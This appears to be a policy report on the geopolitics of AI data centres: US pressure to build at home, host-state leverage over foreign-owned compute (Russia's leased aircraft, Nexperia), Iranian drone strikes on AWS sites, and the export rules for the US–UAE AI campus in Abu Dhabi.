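The United States already has most of the world's compute, and President Trump wants companies to keep building there. At a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, he first said the government would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". He gave competition with China as the reason and said he had not yet told his officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He also said his administration would block a planned data centre in Finland, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 identifies as a Google project in *特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026).

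Trump did not say how the tax would work, who would pay it or when it would start, and by early December the administration had published no measure to carry it out. Washington's other steps that week also favored building at home. Along with the new chip restrictions, they included a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which the Senate passed and which now goes to the House (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). Ten days after the threat, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) recommended global partnerships instead.

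A tax on building data centres could affect several large projects abroad. In September Anthropic leased a campus in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, and OpenAI has signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt site in Patagonia, according to 凤凰网. Companies go abroad partly to be near their users and partly because Americans increasingly object to data centres. In June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban them permanently. It is not yet clear whether a tax on building would also apply to a company that rents, as Anthropic does in Queensland.

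Phillips-Robins and colleagues had already argued against building only at home. They cite an estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while the American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. They also warn that allies whom Washington leaves out will make their own arrangements, perhaps with China. But Brookings points out that a foreign host could compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. It asks which kinds of computing could go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than concluding that frontier sites must stay at home. Trump's threat did not distinguish between kinds of computing or host countries.

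If the tax ever came, it would show how far nationality jurisdiction reaches. The US government could make a site in Finland unprofitable without Finland's consent and without territorial authority over the site. The share of compute located in the United States would rise, while the share operated by American companies would hardly change. The remark surprised the president's own staff, so it is weak evidence of future policy, but it reveals a good deal about the politics. A government that objects to a Google data centre in an allied country is very unlikely to send its frontier clusters to neutral ground, let alone to China.

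### What a host controls when the rest is foreign

The EU designed its planned AI gigafactories for sovereignty, which makes them a good test of it. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that their chips will still be American. Their main customers may be American too. Open Future found that the tender lets global cloud companies serve as anchor customers, the large early clients whose contracts make a site viable. These companies may keep control over the capacity they rent, and the services they provide there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. The EU seems to expect that European demand will not fill the sites at first, and it requires bidders to plan for a wider range of customers later.

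If Washington ordered such a customer to leave and stopped the supply of chips, the host would keep the building, the power connection and any hardware the European operator owned. The chips would keep working, but the site would soon fall behind, since companies replace this equipment every three to six years. The models would be a more immediate problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that hosting a data centre does not give a government control of the models trained there, and that a local copy loses its value without regular updates from the provider.

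The host could therefore stop the work much more easily than it could continue it. The power to stop it is enough to tax and regulate the operator, and to threaten to switch the site off. It is much less useful to the military and to anyone worried about being cut off, who have the most pressing reasons to want compute at home. They would also need a domestic operator, spare chips and models that nobody abroad can withdraw. Openly published models would meet the last need, though they are somewhat weaker. Few countries have the other two, and domestic operators are the exception outside the United States and China.

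### Terms for hosting abroad

A site at home gives governments less than they hope for, so they might accept sites abroad in return for other benefits. The easiest to offer are tax revenue and a vote. A treaty could let the state that owns the chips tax the income from them wherever they are, and could give it a seat on the body that writes the rules for all declared sites. For a country with very little compute, that seat might be worth more than the influence it could get from hosting one small cluster.

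Access to AI compute in another country is hard to guarantee. An article in the online journal Just Security proposes agreements modelled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. No such agreements exist for AI. AI capability cannot be stored like oil, so the reserve would have to be spare computing capacity. A cautious state would want its share spread over at least two host countries so that neither could cut off all its access alone.

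States might also move only part of their compute abroad. Brookings notes that location matters much less for training a model than for running one, because users notice delays. A government could place its large training clusters abroad and keep enough chips at home for its army, hospitals and companies. But chips that run models can also train them, and any large economy would keep enough at home for a quick breakout. Moving the training clusters would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it, and inspectors would have to watch the home clusters as well.

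When a state moves a compute site abroad, the new host gains the power to switch it off, and no payment fully makes up for that. The state would want strong legal protection against the host, or something of the host's to hold in return.

Europe offers the best evidence that some governments would accept such terms. European states already share supercomputers, including one in Finland. In November 2026 five companies, including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia, announced a bid for a single gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, under European governance. These countries share a market and a court where they can hold one another to their promises. Even so, the plan gives each country a site on its own soil, and Portugal has set aside up to €200 million for computing time at a gigafactory in Portugal.

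The states most likely to place their compute abroad are therefore those with few chips, slow grids and a neighbour they trust. Germany might put a training cluster in Finland if it had guaranteed access and kept its military work at home. The United States has little reason to accept such terms because the chips, operators and models that other governments are trying to get are already on its soil. China is short of advanced chips, but placing them abroad would not get it more, and the host could seize them.

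## What a host state can do to a facility, and what its enemies can do

A government can usually get what it wants from the foreign owner of a data centre without seizing it. It can use milder measures, and because it can repeat or withdraw them, the owner may give way to a threat alone. The table lists measures from mildest to most severe, with rough estimates of their timings.

| Host's measure | Time to take effect | What the owner can do |
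|---|---|---|
| Refuse permits, raise taxes | Months | Build the next phase elsewhere; bring a claim under an investment treaty |
| Refuse visas | Weeks | Train local staff; run the software from abroad |
| Cut power or water | Minutes to days | Run generators; move customers to other sites |
| Compel access to data | Hours to weeks | Keep encryption keys abroad; delete or move the data |
| Impose managers | A day | Withhold chips and software; ask its own government to retaliate |
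| Expropriate | A day | Erase the models; lock the chips, if the hardware allows it; seek sanctions and compensation |

Permits and taxes seldom threaten a working cluster, but AI companies keep expanding their sites, and a host state can delay the next building indefinitely. If the host has signed an investment treaty with the owner's country, the owner can sue the host before an international tribunal. Such cases usually take years, and tribunals mostly award money rather than order the property returned. Refusing visas does the most harm during construction, when the owner needs specialists from several countries. Later, a small local crew can replace failed parts while engineers abroad manage the software.

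Cutting the power is the host's fastest way to stop the chips, and it costs the host little. The 100-megawatt site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled earns more than $6 million a day. If the local utility charges $70 a megawatt-hour, a shutdown costs it about $170,000 a day in sales, while the owner loses nearly forty times as much. Generators can keep the site running only while the diesel lasts, and the host's police can stop the fuel trucks. However, the host cannot use the chips without power either, so a power cut can help it bargain but cannot help with a breakout.

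A host state can reverse a power cut whenever it likes, but nobody can undo the copying of a model. Brookings points out that even close allies have legal and intelligence powers that do not always suit American interests. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit line. Keeping the encryption keys abroad protects stored files, but most systems decrypt a model while they run it, and a host with its own people inside the building could look for the decrypted copy.

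If the host takes over the management or the whole site, engineers abroad may have a few minutes or hours to erase the models and revoke the passwords before they lose access. The host would still have the chips and could load openly published models and software onto them. To stop the host from using the chips, the owner would need hardware locks built into them, which the host would have had to accept when it took delivery.

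### The obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon, gives the classic account of how a host state gains power over a foreign investor. Before a company opens a mine, the government needs its money and skill, and offers low taxes to get them. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the investment away, the risk of failure has passed, and local staff have learned much of the work. The government can then demand better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It fitted the period well, as oil- and copper-producing states first raised taxes on foreign companies and then nationalised them. Chile took over its American-owned copper mines in 1971.

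As with a mine, the owner of a data centre spends most of the money before the site earns anything. But AI chips lose value as they age, whereas copper ore keeps its value in the ground. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that hosts 5 per cent of it and receives no new chips would have about 1.5 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two. The host therefore has to keep the owner willing to send more chips. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, tested Vernon's idea on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries and found little sign that their bargaining position weakened as it had in mining. Companies that kept bringing in new technology kept some bargaining power.

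Fast ageing therefore protects the owner in an ordinary commercial dispute, but much less under a treaty that froze the world's stock of chips, because the host's 5 per cent share would not shrink. Better algorithms would also make the seized chips more useful if the host could obtain the new methods. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster could after two years do work that had needed nine times as many chips. A single forbidden training run would also finish long before the chips aged.

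### Russia and the leased aircraft

Like AI chips, airliners are expensive, often owned by foreign companies, and dependent on parts and software from a few Western suppliers. In February 2022 Russian airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft leased from abroad. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher 2025), the English High Court's judgment on the owners' insurance claims, recounts day by day how Russia kept the planes.

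Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The next day the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases. AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, asked Russian airlines on 26 February to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland, and other owners soon made similar demands. On 5 March the Russian aviation regulator advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad, where creditors or governments might hold them. Russia banned the export of aircraft and engines from 10 March. On 14 March President Putin signed a law that led to the planes being re-registered in Russia, under rules that did not require the owners' consent.

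The owners recovered some planes when they left Russia. AerCap got one back during maintenance in Taiwan and others in Turkey and Egypt, and Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said the country had lost 78 aircraft in this way. Racks of chips stay in the host's territory, so a data-centre owner would have no such chance to recover them.

Counts of the planes that stayed in Russia vary, probably because they cover different groups of aircraft. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) puts the leased fleet at 515 when the war began. A Russian government plan of June 2022 mentioned about 700 passenger aircraft, and Savelyev spoke of almost 800 on the Russian register.

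Savelyev told legislators in March 2022 that "we took someone else's property". By June he denied any expropriation, arguing that the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts. The foreign companies still nominally owned the planes. A treaty for declared facilities would therefore need to forbid a host from taking control by any means, because a ban on expropriation alone would still let the host ban exports and block bank accounts.

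A trial in London decided who should pay. According to the High Court's summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, which the owners had insured for more than $4.5 billion. Most of the argument was about what caused the loss. The insurers who covered ordinary risks would owe the money if the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, and the war-risk insurers would owe it if the Russian government had caused the loss. Mr Justice Butcher held on 11 June 2025 that the owners lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022 because of Russia's export ban, so the war-risk insurers had to pay.

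AerCap won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under the broader policy (Claims Journal, 2026). It may yet lose that award, because on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal let the insurers challenge the ruling on all their grounds, including whether the planes counted as lost at all (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*, 2026). In May, two of the insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, failed to recover about $340 million after paying AerCap (Corry, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*, 2026). Four years on, the litigation was still about money, and no court had tried to bring back a plane.

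Cutting off parts did not bring the planes back either. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft, spare parts, maintenance and insurance. In September 2022 Putin asked how long Russia could keep flying the planes, "one year, two, three?" In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed keeping the rules that let airlines use them in force until the end of 2028, according to Meduza. By then Russian airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of the 407 planes that remained in dispute. Airlines can strip grounded planes for parts, and a host could do the same with failed servers. The planes have flown for more than four years without official Western support, about as long as many companies keep an AI chip before replacing it.

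### The Netherlands and Nexperia

A host can also take control of a facility without changing its ownership, and friendly democracies do this too. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes simple components for cars and electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Baker McKenzie (2025) describes this extension as part of the background to the Dutch decision.

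That same day the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no minister had used since 1952. The Dutch government (2025) accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while the factories kept running (Evertiq, 2025). In October, at the request of Nexperia board members, a business court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under a trustee. The government says the court acted independently of the order.

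China soon banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The ban was effective because Nexperia makes 70 per cent of its chips in Europe but packages them in China, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. By early November some European carmakers had only a few days' supply left. China then began to grant exemptions after talks with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

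But the court's measures stayed in place, and the company split, leaving each government with the part on its own soil. The Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, which found Chinese suppliers and began making some of its own wafers. The court-appointed officials now say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and they are looking for outside investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

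Wingtech has since claimed up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty between the two countries, and 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) from Nexperia and its managers in a Chinese court, which has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, its parent, for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

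The export ban achieved in 50 days what the treaty claim had not in most of a year, but it worked because the Netherlands badly needed goods that were in China. The owner of a data centre may have no comparable leverage. Its home government can withhold new chips, which would take time to hurt the host, or other exports that the host depends on. The home government would be in a stronger position if it had something valuable to the host on its own soil, which is the idea behind proposals for rivals to host each other's compute.

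In both cases the host acted when it thought the owner was about to take something away. The lessors were recalling their planes, and the Dutch minister believed technology was leaving for China. A state or company that announces its departure from a shared compute site would give the host a similar reason to act first, and the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft would give it plenty of time to do so.

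### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

A host state can keep all its promises and its enemies can still attack the facility. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies.

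Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fault in one should not stop the others. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline. About 60 services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn (2026) describes outages in banking and payments. On 30 April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

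On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain had reached several zones at once, which is more than the system was designed to survive. Spreading copies across neighbouring buildings protects against fires and faulty equipment, but an enemy can choose to hit all the buildings.

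Customers with copies in other regions could keep working from those regions. The owner of a large training cluster could also keep a copy of its model in another country, but it would lose the chips, and a cluster's value comes from having them together in one place.

Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings reports this claim without confirming it. About a month later, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

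### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the usual test for buildings and other objects. An object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most international lawyers regard the test as customary law that binds every state.

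A data centre that serves only banks and shops is not a lawful military target, but one where an army stores intelligence or runs targeting software probably is, even if most of its customers are civilians. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber warfare by a group of international lawyers, takes this view of computer systems with both military and civilian users. The attacker must still take precautions, and must call off the attack if it expects civilian casualties or damage that would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether lost services, such as frozen bank payments, count as damage.

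If Iran's claim about Bahrain was true, the site may have been a lawful target, provided that disabling it offered a real advantage. The claim does not justify the strikes on the two Emirati sites. A government also cannot make every building of 18 companies a lawful target by listing the companies, because the test applies to each object separately. Whether Iran had any right to use force in Bahrain and the Emirates is a different question, which depends on the rules of self-defence in the UN Charter and on what those states had done in the war.

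The United States reads the test more broadly than most states do and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds a war. If a Gulf state earned much of its income from selling computing power, its data centres might fall into that category even if they had no military customers.

Declared facilities raise a harder problem, because the same chips can train a medical model one month and a weapons system the next. Under the usual reading, an attacker needs good reason to think the other side intends to use a cluster for military purposes, not just that it could. If the agreement kept military work out of declared sites and let inspectors check, they could provide evidence against such an intention. Armed forces would then need separate clusters, which would be targets, and governments would have to decide how much of these clusters to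 show inspectors.

Negotiators could give declared sites special protection. The 1977 protocol does this for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because an attack could release floodwater or radiation on civilians. Data centres pose no such danger, so the case for protecting them would have to rest on their civilian uses and the value of the agreement. A blanket ban on attacks would also conflict with the MIRI draft, which allows military strikes as a last resort.

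### Political pressure and physical danger

Brookings separates two risks of putting AI infrastructure abroad. The first is dependency, which lets the host apply political pressure. The second is physical exposure, the danger that someone destroys the site. An owner can reduce its dependency by agreement with the host, for instance through penalties for interference or guaranteed capacity in another country. No agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety, because it does not bind outside attackers.

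The other parties to a treaty that limits AI have much more to fear from a host seizing a cluster than from a drone destroying it. The owner loses its property either way, but only a seizure gives the host computing power that it may put to forbidden use.

Measures against one risk can increase the other. Foreign troops around a data centre would make seizure harder but strengthen an enemy's argument that the site is military. Spreading chips over several countries weakens each host and leaves less for one attack to destroy, but it creates more places to inspect. Burying the buildings would help against drones, and the Emirates are considering it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The developers of the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi have changed its design. But a buried cluster is also harder for other states to disable if its host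 breaks out. Brookings cautions that any form of hardening may fail against a long campaign by cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply.

A register of declared facilities would help an attacker because it would list the location and contents of every site. This adds little danger for the biggest clusters, which are easy to find anyway. It adds more for sites with a thousand chips or fewer, so a state with hostile neighbours could reasonably ask that only the inspectors see those entries.

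An enemy may not need to attack a facility if it can frighten or pressure the host state. The Modern War Institute's analysts consider Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore where American and Chinese companies have both built data centres. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think that in a regional war Beijing might press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access to their sites. Malaysia would then be acting against companies with which it had no quarrel.

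## The US–UAE AI campus

The AI campus in Abu Dhabi is the most developed example of a country hosting frontier compute under another country's conditions. American companies plan to run American chips there, on land and electricity that the Emirati state provides. The US government set security conditions for supplying the chips and has since rewritten them. No treaty makes the campus a declared facility or gives international inspectors a right to enter it, but the deal is a test of what a supplier can demand of a host and how long those terms last.

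### From the 2025 framework to the first chips

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a plan for a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres, the largest such campus outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American partners. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised to tighten checks on customers. G42 is very close to the host state, since Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls it, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

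The announcement did not specify the number of chips. Bloomberg reported a quota of up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42 and much of the rest for American operations in the region, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. The UAE was to match the chip exports with investment in the United States. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

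Deliveries fell far behind the quota. The first export licence, in October 2025, covered only chips that American companies would operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a critical account in Just Security, reports that the department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges, and that it attached security and reporting requirements. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

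Leber et al. estimate that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the reported quota would fill 1.4 gigawatts a year, and the whole campus in about three and a half years. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would hold about 350,000 chips. If each counts as about 2.5 H100s, that is close to 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world stock. The share will be smaller by the time the phase is complete, because the world stock is growing fast.

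None of this was confirmed to be running by mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), dated 26 October, still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year, as did a 17 November newswire release published in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026).

### Who may receive chips under the July 2026 rule

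The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, changed the terms in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The full text is in the Federal Register under the title *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

American export rules sort countries into groups, and since May 2025 the Bureau had enforced its licence requirement for advanced AI chips only in some of them. The UAE was in one of these, D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The July rule removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the equivalent group for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to A:5, alongside America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia.

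On its own, that move would have let every company in the UAE buy chips without a licence. The Bureau therefore kept the licence requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of recipients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) cites this to correct press reports that the rule had removed the requirement for the whole country.

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under the easier terms for allies? | Limits |
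|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investment company | No | No | The Bureau intends to review its licence applications favourably |
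| Any other company in the UAE | No | No | Needs a licence, or must apply to join the list |

A company that wants to join the list asks the Bureau for an advisory opinion. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Bureau considers each applicant's record and its ability to comply with the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that G42 and Core42 were the only commercial Emirati companies on the list when the firm reviewed the rule.

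The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot take delivery of chips for an unlisted company to use as its own. Renting out computing time is different. The Bureau had held since 2009 that selling it over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Until recently, Washington could limit whom an Emirati data centre served mainly by writing conditions into the licence for its chips. Those conditions stopped applying to new shipments once G42 no longer needed a licence.

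The Bureau closed much of this gap four months later. Since 19 November 2026 a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the total across linked sites, and the rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived.

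The new control also applies to the listed companies in the UAE, because the July rule did not exempt them from controls on how buyers use the chips, such as this one. A Chinese customer could still rent up to the threshold without triggering the control. At the speeds assumed for the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold, 760 H100s would reach that draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The November rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, which would cover ordinary business at some of the largest Chinese companies.

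### Authority moves from the site to the operator

Before July, chips bound for Abu Dhabi needed a licence regardless of who ordered them. Now whether they need one depends mostly on the recipient. Microsoft can bring chips to the campus without a licence because it is on the list, and its subsidiaries qualify automatically. A nearby Emirati company that is not listed still needs a licence for the same chips.

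G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their approval if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. The United States is thus using access to chips to change the operators' nationality, and with it the law they must obey.

The rule does not define a "U.S. company". It could mean a company incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or owned mainly by American investors. Leber and his co-authors cite reports that Emirati officials promised mainly American ownership. Different tests can lead to different conclusions about who is in charge. Sheikh Tahnoon could sell most of G42's shares and keep the votes that choose its directors, and a company incorporated in Delaware could still have all its managers in Abu Dhabi. The rule is also somewhat unclear about what happens if G42 converts in time, because its approval expires on the same date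 unless the Bureau gives notice.

If the conversion is genuine, the US government would gain the same authority over G42 that it already has over Microsoft. It would still have no power to enforce an order in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE's national security adviser would probably remain an important figure in the company and would probably prevail if he opposed the order.

Other recent American rules follow the same pattern. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery in the UAE or Malaysia, according to Mondaq (2026). The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if their suppliers report the transactions. American operators will probably account for more of the compute in these countries as a result,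 including compute that the host governments count as their own.

### The redesign after the Iranian attacks

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 led Emirati officials to reconsider the campus. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

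Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the first phase would go ahead at the original site with added protection, and that the rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across several places in the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

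Dispersing the project across several sites would change its legal character as well as its vulnerability. In 2025 the two governments described one campus where American operators would work side by side under one set of rules. A network of sites could include an American-run cluster in one emirate, a G42 cluster in another and a military one inside a mountain. Negotiators would have to decide whether a single agreement should cover them all.

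The campus's air-defence batteries would belong to the Emirati or American armed forces, so soldiers of a party to the agreement would control the approaches to a site that inspectors are supposed to reach at short notice.

### How the campus does on the four tests

**Host leverage** is high, though the UAE would lose income by using it. The Emirati state controls the land, the builder and the electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. It would then take about a fifth of the enlarged total, so the utilities would lose a major customer if the government cut it off. G42 would lose income too. These losses would matter little to a government that wanted the machines for itself.

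The first 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000 chips, with the computing power of about 175,000 H100s. At half their peak 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. The UAE might struggle to staff such a run against the operators' wishes, since only about 15 per cent of its AI specialists were educated in the country, according to a workforce report cited by Leber et al. But it may not need to seize anything, because its armed forces can now buy the same chips without a licence, and the July rule doesn't limit the number. G42, which the 2025 quota would have limited to about 100,000 chips a year, also has no published limit now.

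**Inspector access** is poor. The United States keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and American operators are accountable to the US government for what they do on site. These arrangements may detect chips going missing from a warehouse, but they give no one the right to enter a G42 hall, let alone a military one, and see what is running. Other states have no role. The November 2025 licence conditions at least required reports, but the July rule removed those conditions for the recipients an inspector would most want to examine.

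Legal protection is weak as well. Neither the published framework nor the July rule bars Emirati officials from the buildings or shields the machines from Emirati courts. The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, so an American operator that lost its site would depend on any arbitration its contracts provide and on help from the US government. In practice, the companies are relying on the UAE's wish to keep receiving chips and American military protection.

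AI compute would be less concentrated if measured by territory, since the full 5 gigawatts would hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice China's estimated stock today. Measured by operator, the original plan left about four-fifths of the chips with American companies, and if G42 becomes a US company, nearly all of the campus will fall under American nationality jurisdiction. But Chris McGuire, who led the White House's chip export policy under President Biden, wrote that the UAE would become "the first real competitor to the United States", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). He and the administration in effect disagree about whether G42 will obey Washington or Abu Dhabi when the two governments are in conflict, and G42's place of incorporation is poor evidence of which it will obey.

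### What the United States received in return

The Bureau justified the July rule mainly by the US alliance with the UAE. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE supported the United States in the war against Iran. The Bureau also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and said the UAE now runs a strong export-control system. It presented the rule as consistent with the 2025 framework.

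Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that Washington got much in return. They note that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The one gain they can identify is the promise about G42's ownership, which they think would give the United States more oversight of the company. They argue that the administration gave away control over compute, one of its most valuable assets, and that China may now find it easier to use American chips through the Gulf.

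McGuire also argues that, because chips are scarce, those sent to the UAE are unavailable to American developers. This objection holds for as long as the shortage lasts. It is weaker for chips that American companies would install in the UAE, since those companies could still use them, though in a place policed by a foreign government.

Some critics suspect a private motive for the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought a 49 per cent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*. Leber et al. put the price at half a billion dollars. The Commerce Department said it acted because the UAE had taken steps to protect American technology. The purchase does not prove that the rule was a favour, but it gives a future Congress or president a reason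 to reopen the decision.

The critics' strongest argument is about timing. The United States had the most influence while it approved each shipment, and in November 2025 it used that influence to obtain reports and press for the promised investments. It then let G42 buy unlimited chips for nine months in exchange for a promise that G42 need not keep until the end of that period. If G42 stocks up before April and then fails to convert, Washington can refuse further chips but cannot recall those already delivered. Slow deliveries and the war may limit how many chips G42 receives by then.

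Their argument about China, that the July rule removed the limits on remote access by Chinese companies, is weaker now that the November rule has restored limits for large customers. The November rule also goes further than the old licences, because it applies to data centres everywhere. But G42 will supply most of the information about who its customers are, and the Bureau's main sanction is to stop future exports.

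### What a multilateral agreement could borrow

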